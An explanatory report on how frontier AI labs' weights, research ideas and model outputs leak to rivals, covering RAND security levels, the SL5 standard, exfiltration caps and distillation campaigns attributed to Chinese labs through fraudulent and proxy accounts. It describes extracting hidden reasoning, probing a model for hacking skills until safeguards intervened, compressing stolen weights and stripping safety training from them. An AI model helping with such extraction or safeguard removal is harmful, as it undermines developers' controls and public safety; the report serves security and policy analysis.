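# How AI labs' research leaks to rivals: published ideas, model weights and model outputs

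## What an AI lab's intellectual property is and how it gets out

A frontier AI lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the leading American examples, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are two of their Chinese rivals. Building such a model takes vast computing infrastructure, specialist staff and billions of dollars. Much of what this spending produces is information: files of numbers, code, documents, datasets and employees' know-how. Information is easy to copy, so a rival that obtains the right piece can avoid part of the cost. Labs, governments and independent researchers disagree about how much a rival gains from each piece and about when the copying is wrong.

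A rival would want four things from a lab: its model weights, its research know-how, its training data and exercises, and the behaviour of the finished model, which customers pay for. Following a model from training to sale shows why a lab can keep some of these secret while selling another.

### From training to sale

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. Given any text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, according to *Kimi K3*, the company's public description of the model. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities. The software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process, so a 750-word answer takes about a thousand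 rounds.

The weights determine the scores. They are billions or trillions of numbers that the model combines with its input by multiplication and addition, and at the start of training they are close to random. In the first long stage, pretraining, the lab runs an enormous amount of text through the model. At each position, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next in the text, then adjusts every weight very slightly to make that token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode grammar, facts and a fair amount of skill.

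After pretraining, a model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. The later stages, called post-training, teach it to do so. In supervised fine-tuning, the lab trains the model on example requests paired with good responses, adjusting its weights by the same method as in pretraining. People or other models then pick the better of two answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they picked. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task on its own, and a checker rewards the successful ones, such as a program that passes its tests or a correct sum. This requires a large stock of tasks with reliable checkers. Reinforcement learning has also produced models that write out long working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer.

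Nathan Lambert points out in *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training that text from other AI models is now used in every one of these steps, from writing the example requests to checking the answers. He says labs still treat human judgements of which answer is better as a competitive advantage, so training data remains an asset in its own right.

A provider can sell the use of a model while keeping the weights on its own servers. The customer sends a request through an API, a paid interface for other people's software, and the servers run the model and return text. One request and its response make up an exchange, and the provider bills by the token. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) records in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.

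Some developers publish the weights anyway. Leung (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, draws the contrast between closed models, which outsiders reach only through a paid API, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, and by far the largest at its announcement, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. When Willison wrote, seven providers were already offering it on one marketplace, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can open the same shop. (Moonshot's licence requires the larger ones to reach an agreement with it first.)

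### Ideas, weights and outputs

Know-how, weights and behaviour leave a lab by different channels, and each gives a rival a different head start.

Ideas are the easiest kind of intellectual property to take out of a lab. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) use the term algorithmic insights for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. These insights get out through published papers, employees who change jobs, conversations and stolen documents. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with code access could see the details of many projects, and much of its research documentation on GitHub and the messaging service Slack (*OpenAI employees warned about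 operational security lapses for years*, The Indian Express). OpenAI replied that it has restricted access to sensitive work and that the repository does not contain model weights. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google employee whom prosecutors accused of stealing thousands of pages of AI documents on behalf of China. That October, US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

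A stolen idea gives its holder a better way to build models, and it can remain useful for several generations of them. The holder still needs chips, data and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that without those, an insight may be hard to use, though its holder could sell it to someone better equipped.

A model's weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and the hardware to run it can use the model, train it further and benefit from it without doing their own research. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, a thief could also run the model without the safeguards its developer applies to the commercial version. Two people familiar with recent security assessments told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic rate at or slightly below level three on RAND's five-point security scale, which suggests that they can withstand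 conventional cyberattacks but not espionage by technically advanced states. The weights do not include the recipe or the data for the next model, although some of the developer's techniques can be seen in the file.

Outputs are the product, so every customer receives them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and a third Chinese lab, MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Collected outputs are samples of a model's behaviour, such as worked answers, code and sequences of tool use. Anthropic said another purpose was to have Claude write tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. A rival can therefore rebuild part of a lab's training material without seeing the original.

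A rival that has collected many outputs still needs its own model that is good enough to learn from them, and a post-training operation to train it. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, adds a limit that comes from reinforcement learning. The model in training has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the computing, so another lab's model cannot do that part.

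These channels also overlap. Outsiders can sometimes infer a technique from how a model behaves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of a concept that others easily noticed and reverse-engineered, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. Publishing a model's weights reveals its architecture but not necessarily its training data, as with Kimi K3. Moonshot's description details the architecture, including the 93 layers and the 896 specialised sub-networks, of which 16 process any given token, but omits the training data. NVIDIA's page for the model lists the size, collection and labelling of that data as undisclosed.

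### Two meanings of distillation

The argument over outputs is about distillation, a term whose meaning has changed since researchers coined it. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) described how to compress a large model, or several models working together, into a small one that was cheaper to run. Bucilă and colleagues had worked on a similar idea in 2006, according to the thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015). The large model is called the teacher and the small one the student. The student learns which answer is right and also learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible answer.

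Suppose the teacher labels a photograph and gives 90 per cent to "dog", 9 per cent to "wolf" and a tiny fraction of one per cent to "car". The student can learn from these numbers that this dog looks rather like a wolf and hardly at all like a car, which the label "dog" alone would not teach it. A surprising amount of what the teacher has learned is in the small numbers, so Hinton, Vinyals and Dean raised a setting called the temperature to make the differences between them larger before training the student on them.

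For a language model, the same procedure needs the teacher's full list of probabilities at every step, about 160,000 for Kimi K3. A lab has that list for its own models. According to Interconnects, distillation in this technical sense is impossible through an API because providers do not expose the necessary information. The usual token-by-token version also needs a student and teacher that split text into the same tokens, which Lambert says is partly why it does well within a lab's own family of models.

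In the present, looser sense, distillation means training a weaker model on text that a stronger one writes. The student learns to predict the teacher's answers, as it would with human-written examples in supervised fine-tuning. At each step it is trained only on the token the teacher chose, not on the probabilities behind the choice. The two senses are mathematically related, because the teacher's text is sampled from its probabilities and so roughly approximates them. Some people use the word even more broadly; scaling01, for example, would count using a stronger model to judge a weaker one's answers.

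A student model trained only on another model's text learns more from reasoning traces, the written steps leading to an answer, than from answers alone. Lambert notes that closed APIs have stopped returning these traces. Google at first showed its Gemini models' traces but soon hid them, and Interconnects gives fear of distillation as the likely reason. Moonshot's API for Kimi K3 does return the reasoning text.

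Both sides of the dispute benefit from the two meanings of "distillation". Anthropic calls distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that labs use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It reserves "illicit distillation" for taking a competitor's outputs without permission. When US officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique of AI development, according to the Reuters reporting in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. That is correct in either sense, but it doesn't settle whether a company may use false accounts to collect a competitor's answers in bulk. The word also helps accusers, because it suggests a concentrated copy of the whole teacher model. A set of text samples is not such a copy, and Reuters reports that the process cannot reproduce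 a leading model's full capabilities.

### What the size of a leak tells

Since all three channels carry information, it is tempting to compare them in bytes.

One byte per parameter (a parameter is one weight) is a reasonable convention for estimating a model's size. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and takes up 958.52 gigabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* (Willison, 2025). The convention gives 2.8 terabytes for the later Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, but the download is 1.56 terabytes because Moonshot stores the weights in a four-bit format, or half a byte each.

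The best-documented leak of model outputs is the one Anthropic described. It reported about 16.5 million exchanges across three labs (150,000 for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax). Anthropic gave no token count, but Interconnects guesses that each exchange was 10,000 to 25,000 tokens long. The total would then be 165 to 413 billion tokens, or 0.66 to 1.65 terabytes at four bytes of text per token. By comparison, the text of a technical paper is about 100 kilobytes.

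| What leaks | How the figure comes about | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 weights, by convention | 2.8 trillion parameters × 1 byte | 2.8 terabytes |
| Kimi K3 weights, actual download | mostly 4 bits per parameter | 1.56 terabytes |
| Outputs from the three campaigns | 16.5 million exchanges × 10,000–25,000 tokens × 4 bytes | 0.66–1.65 terabytes |
| One technical paper | text only | 100 kilobytes |

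At the upper estimate, the outputs take up slightly more storage than the Kimi K3 download, but the download is a complete model that anyone with the right machines can run. To benefit from the outputs, a lab has to train a model on them, and Interconnects reports many cases in which a teacher model's outputs unexpectedly made the student model worse. Much of the text may never be used to train a student, because labs often use a strong model to generate a great many tokens while refining data, then keep only a few good ones.

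The paper is 28 million times smaller than the weights, if each weight is stored in one byte, but it could still be worth more than either of the two larger items to a lab that already has chips and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design that underlies today's language models, as an idea compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call. Smaller secrets are harder to guard, because a thief needs time and bandwidth to move terabytes out of a building, while an employee can carry out a good idea without writing anything down.

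People disagree about which channel matters most. Some think the weights most need guarding, others that rivals gain most from outputs, and others that research ideas matter more than either. Defenders of current practice argue that training on a rival's outputs is normal and that the labs overstate the harm. The disagreement is about five questions: what a rival can learn from a set of weights, how much capability passes through outputs, what an API reveals besides its answers, whether a lab can protect its outputs while keeping the service useful, and which kinds of copying the law treats as theft.

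## The view that weights are the asset most worth guarding

The argument for guarding weights above everything else is that a thief who has them needs little more to use the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and five co-authors, makes this case, drawing on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. To build an equivalent model, an outsider would need the same computing power, training data and algorithmic improvements as the original developer. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who holds the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the file may reveal, and chips to run it on. Running the model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, so the money spent training GPT-4 would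 pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

The thief also escapes the provider's control. When customers use a model through an API, the provider can log, limit or refuse their requests, or close their accounts. It can do none of this to someone who runs a copy on their own machines. That person can also remove the safety training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres. The lab cannot get the file back or find out how many more copies exist. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a hidden mark in the weights is a cheap and effective way to trace a stolen model to its owner, but this tracing happens only after the theft. By 2024 at least one leading model had already leaked and could not be recovered.

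(None of this applies to models whose developers publish the weights. RAND's authors say there is no value in securing particular copies of those.)

### Five classes of attacker and five levels of defence

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways of getting at a lab's weights, in nine categories. Some are ordinary, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others include compromised suppliers, bribed employees, armed break-ins and a military takeover. The list also includes copying a model through its answers. A method made the list if RAND found a real case of it or if enough of its experts vouched for it. Attackers have already used the great majority of the 38.

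The experts then helped to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method would be against an average technology company with basic security. Each method got a separate score for each of five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for state-level attackers, and a lab that has only prepared for criminals may never have considered them. A lab with excellent network security can also still lose its weights through a forgotten copy on a less secure server.

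Each security level is the defence needed against one class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept only on servers, encryption in transit, outside security reviews |
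| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | Access only through software that resists copying, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

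The top two levels differ mainly in how badly a state wants the weights. By RAND's account, the leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 level-four operations a year and reserve their highest effort for a handful. RAND says a level-four system "can likely" stop its attackers, but only that a level-five system could plausibly be claimed to do so. In 2024, RAND judged level five impossible to achieve at the time and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies.

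The scores and levels are pooled expert judgements, not measurements. The experts largely agreed about levels one and two but disagreed more as the levels rose. RAND suspects the scores understate the threat, because the public never hears of most operations by well-resourced states.

### One large file in few places

Weights should also be easier to contain than a lab's other secrets, and not only because of their size. Many researchers need to know a model's architecture to do their jobs, and training data often comes from public sources or commercial suppliers that others can use too. But hardly anyone needs to read the whole file of weights. A researcher testing a model needs to query it and may need to see some of its internal workings, but does not need a copy of the weights.

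The first job is therefore to find every copy of the weights and move them all to a small number of monitored machines, which RAND treats as a precondition for many other controls. The next is to cut the number of people with access. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how far to cut. Some said that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND's way around this is a narrow software interface, a program that lets staff use the weights through a few simple operations and makes copying hard. Many people can then work with a model while few are able to take its weights.

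Encryption protects the weights while they are stored or moving, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing protects the decrypted weights by keeping them in an area of the hardware that other software on the machine cannot read. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though RAND considered it too immature for everyday use in mid-2024.

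The last control is a cap on how much data can leave a lab's machines. Suppose a lab keeps a 2.8-terabyte model (the size of Kimi K3 at one byte per parameter) on machines whose only outgoing link carries 10 megabits a second. Stealing the file would take about 26 days, even if the thief used the entire link. The same link could still send customers around 300,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes each. Images, audio and video are much larger, though, and a lab with heavy traffic needs more capacity, which a thief could also use. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate customers, while others thought them useless and crippling.

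Two things weaken the protection that 26 days of copying time gives a lab. Brown and colleagues found, in tests on small models, that thieves could shrink weights by a factor of 16 with little loss of quality, so a lab has to set its cap with a wide margin. RAND also reports that most advanced state intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them, which makes 26 days very little time. A safer cap would be low enough that the copying lasts longer than the model is worth stealing. At one megabit a second, the same file would take 259 days.

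A lab can also check what goes through the link. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends letting a message out only in reply to an incoming request, and checking that the reply is the model's output. Anthropic says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it has built a prototype of such a check, which runs on its live service and tests whether outputs come from a particular set of weights.

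### The SL5 Standard

Capping a link doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk or tampering with a chip before delivery. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that Thiergart co-leads, has spent most of its effort so far on such problems. Its members include security engineers from the labs, government specialists and data-centre operators. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is designed for an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The web version (SL5 Task Force, 2026) has 43 controls in 10 families. They are additions to the US government's general catalogue of security controls, so an organisation that already follows the catalogue can see what is new.

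The task force wants labs to be able to reach level five by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. This first draft therefore concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff, which nobody can change in six months. The buildings follow the rules that US intelligence agencies apply to rooms for highly classified material, with shielding against stray radio signals and double-door entrances that stop one person from slipping in behind another. New security features in AI chips take years to develop, so a lab has to request them while the manufacturer is still designing the chip. Thiergart and colleagues find that current products fall short. For example, memory protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial designs do not account for physical attacks.

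Staff fall into five tiers, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each step. Only the top tier may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and even then two people must be present. The task force is not sure that a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

The draft describes a network inside the buildings that has no outside connection and contains smaller "weight enclaves" that hold the models. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only approved, signed code. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and anything larger has to travel on encrypted disks. The SL5 Task Force has not yet settled the exact limit. To stay under a tight one, labs can do more work inside the enclave, such as deleting a model's reasoning text before sending its answer. But the limit may prevent them from training one model across several sites, because training involves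 moving a great deal of data between machines.

A network without an outside connection cannot serve paying customers. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open problem whether a lab could run models for use at all at level five. The draft assumes a lab whose most valuable model works mainly inside the company, on AI research. That may suit a lab that keeps its best model private for some time, but it would poorly suit one that depends on API sales.

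### How well the labs guard their weights now

Estimates of the leading labs' current security, none of them a published audit, cluster around level three. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most were finishing level two and moving into three, while some remained far below that. A 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts them at roughly level three. The Financial Times reported similar ratings for OpenAI and Anthropic in December, though Reuters could not verify them, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

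The labs' own accounts do not contradict the estimates. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions, it described them as a defence against non-state attackers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates some of its measures as closer to level four, such as allowing only listed programs to run. Anthropic's data limits fall short of that level because the network, rather than hardware, enforces them. Anthropic says it aims to be highly protected against "most attackers" who try to steal weights, but cannot promise a specific level of effectiveness against future ones. It aims to finish most of a long list of improvements by July 2027.

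OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes encryption, approval by several people, rate-limited access to model parameters and restricted outgoing traffic for the company's unreleased models. It gives no RAND security level, and an outsider cannot judge from a list of measures how well they work together.

The best-known lapse of 2026 involved access to models rather than their weights. In April, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The route had been open for several weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic closed the route the day it found out, and that nobody took weights or breached its core networks. The incident shows that a supplier's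 staff can be an easier way in than the lab's own, though it did not test how well the weights were protected.

### What stronger security costs

Critics of this view can fairly say that security slows down the labs it is meant to protect. RAND acknowledges that level four reduces productivity and convenience much more than the levels below it. Thiergart, who wants the labs to go further, says that US security clearances take too long for the industry, that dividing information into sealed compartments would have "prohibitive productivity costs", and that engineers do not want to move to remote data centres.

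In 2026 the labs began to report such burdens themselves. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from isolating the company's research systems. OpenAI did this to contain its own models, not to stop thieves, but the measures are similar: stronger barriers around running code and less contact with the internet. Many research jobs were still on hold when OpenAI wrote this in August. In May, Anthropic had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built trial environments to measure the lost productivity, though it gave no figure, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon.

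A lab has little reason to pay these costs when its competitors may not. Members of RAND's team make this point in an essay published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American policy think tank, and add that a company bears only part of the damage if someone compromises its models. They propose that the US government help build the necessary tools and facilities now and let labs decide later whether to use them, arguing that having the option does not slow anyone down.

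That is a good answer for buildings and chips but a less convincing one for people, because a company that has always shared its work freely would have to learn new habits in the middle of a race. The timing is also a problem. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as early as 2027, which is close to the situation the SL5 Standard addresses, but the standard's target date is a year or two later.

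The harder objection is that a determined state may get in whatever the lab does. RAND's experts disagreed about this. A few thought that level-three measures would stop everyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND's authors did not believe that standard products and practices could protect an internet-connected system from such an attacker. They can reply that states mount few such operations, so a lab at level four would still defeat most attackers. The reply is weakest for the very best models, because a state would make those a priority.

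The remaining option is to make theft slow and expensive, and Thiergart claims little more than that for the top level. Delay helps because labs replace their leading models every few months. If a cap on outgoing data makes copying the weights take most of a year, even after compression, an undetected spy still ends up with an old model.

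## The view that rivals gain most from model outputs

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the US security agencies argue that outputs are the channel rivals are exploiting now, and on a large scale. A rival doesn't have to break in, because the lab sends answers to any paying customer. The rival can use a new model on the day it goes on sale, whereas stealing one may take a long time, and it can collect outputs again from each new release.

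Anthropic also argues that the quick progress of Chinese labs depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models. It therefore rejects some people's claim that this progress proves US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China do not work. The company concedes that distilling at scale takes advanced chips, so a lab that is short of them can make only limited use of the answers it collects. It also warns that a model trained on another's answers is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as refusals to help with bioweapons.

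Rivals can also collect outputs only from models that are on sale. Anthropic said in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. Toner (2026), a policy researcher at Georgetown University, told the US Senate in April that Chinese companies could also get models, datasets and algorithmic secrets through intrusions and insiders. She wanted measures against distillation that also help with those threats, such as sharing intelligence about attackers.

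### The first accusations

The dispute began in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and reported very low training costs. Within days, the White House's AI adviser David Sacks said that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's model (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*). OpenAI and Microsoft made similar claims, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026).

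OpenAI at first pursued the matter in private. In February 2026 it sent the House of Representatives' committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs and of using new methods to disguise them, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). That month Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, a figure Lawfare later cited. By April, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute had told the same House committee that Elon Musk's xAI had also made such accusations.

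Anthropic published the first large numbers on 23 February, attributing more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The three companies wanted rather different things from the model.

DeepSeek had the fewest exchanges, at 150,000. It used some of them to have Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Grades like these can serve as the reward when a rival trains its own model with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also collected reasoning across many kinds of task, and harmless replies to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted the replies to teach its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

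Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges covered coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps, for example by operating a computer. MiniMax's 13 million mostly targeted coding agents and tool use. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

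### Alibaba and the larger counts

In June, Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, accusing operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) dates the activity from 22 April to 5 June, which is about 640,000 exchanges a day. The total exceeded February's figures for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax combined. The operators sought software engineering and agentic reasoning capabilities, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. The article also describes Anthropic's own stake in the matter. The company had filed confidentially that month to list its shares, and cheap imitations are a material risk to a business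 preparing to do so.

Anthropic's September report raised the Alibaba figure to over 151 million exchanges for May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million in a day. The report covers seven Chinese labs and gives counts for five of them. The counts cover periods ranging from 14 days to three months, so they are easier to compare as daily averages.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
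|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek averaged more than three times as many exchanges a day. The two Alibaba figures cannot be added together, because their periods overlap by five weeks. But even if all 28.8 million of the earlier exchanges fell inside the overlap, subtracting them from the later figure leaves about 122 million for the eight weeks after 5 June, or 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its pace after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later recognised traffic it had missed.

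Alibaba's operators concentrated on software engineering, low-level kernel code and long tasks. Anthropic says they turned the transcripts into fine-tuning examples for three successive versions of Qwen. The phone maker Xiaomi ran its own users' saved conversations through Claude to get training data for its MiMo models. Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, had Claude write tasks, judge answers and filter training data. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, it also sought hacking skills, trying Anthropic's Fable model first and giving up when the safeguards got in the way. Anthropic also accuses several of these labs of obtaining reasoning that Claude normally hides or summarises.

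Not all of these exchanges were training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and research model designs, which would have helped it even if it had never trained a model on the answers.

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek used Claude to serve their own customers. They forwarded some requests to Claude, presented its replies as their own models' work, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. The customers had no way of knowing, and some sent sensitive material. One IT operator using DeepSeek exposed working credentials for a Russian government database.

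All these numbers come from Anthropic, the company that says it was wronged. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, SCSP, a Washington think tank that shares the labs' concern, labels the February and June figures as allegations that nobody has independently verified. It also describes them as lower bounds, though the true volume could be higher or lower, because Anthropic can count only the traffic it has recognised and may have misclassified some legitimate customers.

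### The proxy market

Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so Chinese users who want it go through resellers, known as proxy services or transfer stations. The resellers open large numbers of accounts with American providers, often using false identities and fake or stolen payment cards. They pass on their customers' requests and return the answers, so the provider cannot see who the customers are. When the provider closes one account, the reseller switches to another. Anthropic says one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones.

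Many resellers save the exchanges that pass through their machines, without telling the users, and sell the transcripts as a second product. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts for its own training, which means that a lab can distill Claude without sending it a request. Closing accounts would not recover the transcripts that resellers have already stored.

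Anthropic says MiniMax went further and set up a proxy service through a shell company. The service sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax built it to collect users' exchanges with those models. That is a reasonable inference, though a reseller might also leave out Chinese models because its customers can easily get them elsewhere.

The same market serves many people who are not training models. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, cited in *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* (Thorbecke, 2026), counts students and professors among the users and thinks the idea that all these accounts serve systematic distillation is probably overblown. Evidence from Anthropic's case files supports her view. A Chinese studio running fake dating apps reached Claude through resellers and used it to write about 2.4 million messages in two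 weeks to deceive lonely Americans. That is around 170,000 messages a day, close to the rate Anthropic attributes to Zhipu. Heavy traffic through a proxy is therefore not enough to establish distillation.

### How the labs identify a rival

Anthropic distinguishes distillation from ordinary use by the pattern of requests. A single request for help with data analysis looks innocent, but tens of thousands of variations on it, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts and all aimed at one narrow skill, suggest that someone is building a training set.

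Anthropic says it identified the companies behind the accounts by matching network addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. The metadata on Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's traffic matched the company's published product plans. Anthropic says it has high confidence in these attributions.

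Evidence that connects the traffic to something outside it, such as a person or a product schedule, is more persuasive than a count alone. But Anthropic holds the underlying records, and shared proxy networks make attribution harder. Some of the accounts in the Alibaba campaign had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an investigator who has identified a network still has to work out which lab sent each request.

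### The joint advisory and its dates

On 8 September 2026 the US government also made these accusations, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA (the signals intelligence agency), CISA (the civilian cyber-defence agency) and the FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They say that companies that do this develop models much faster and more cheaply.

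Their boldest claim is that distillation is the "core" of these companies' AI development, "not merely a supplement." They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale is good evidence that the companies badly wanted the answers, but it cannot show what share of the training data those answers made up, or how the models would have turned out without them.

A more basic problem with the agencies' account of DeepSeek is that most of the twelve American models they say it distilled to train V3 and R1 did not exist yet when those two models first came out. The agencies date the distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but DeepSeek released the original V3, the general-purpose model that R1 builds on, in December 2024 and R1 the following month.

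| Models on the agencies' list | Public release | Earliest DeepSeek version that could have used them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | Original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | Updated V3, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | Updated R1, late May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 | May and July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | Early August 2025 | V3.1 at a stretch, or V3.2 in its experimental form, September 2025 |
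| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Late September 2025 | Final V3.2, December 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", match no OpenAI product exactly. The nearest are GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, and GPT-4.1 nano, from April 2025. So two or perhaps three of the twelve could have contributed to the R1 released in January 2025. Four of the twelve came out after mid-2025, when the agencies' own period ends.

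The accusation can still be true of later versions. DeepSeek kept the names V3 and R1 through several updates, and the agencies may have meant all the versions. FDD reports that some developers accused the updated R1 of drawing on Gemini, which fits the dates. But the agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure comes from the technical report on the original V3, and of the models on the list, only the older OpenAI ones could have supplied data for that version.

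The agencies' list for Moonshot also has an odd entry, GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI gives away that model's weights, so nobody would need a false account to train on its answers.

Measures of how far Chinese models trail American ones do not settle the "core" claim either. SCSP gives approximate scores from an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The best American model led the best Chinese one by about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. The gap widened during a year in which, according to the agencies, more Chinese companies took up distillation. This counts against the idea that distillation drives Chinese progress, though the American labs may simply have sped up. SCSP cautions that a narrowing gap does not show how much of the gain came from Chinese engineering and how much from copying.

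### The replies

The accused companies have mostly left the answering to Beijing. Alibaba had no comment on Anthropic's June letter, according to The Next Web.

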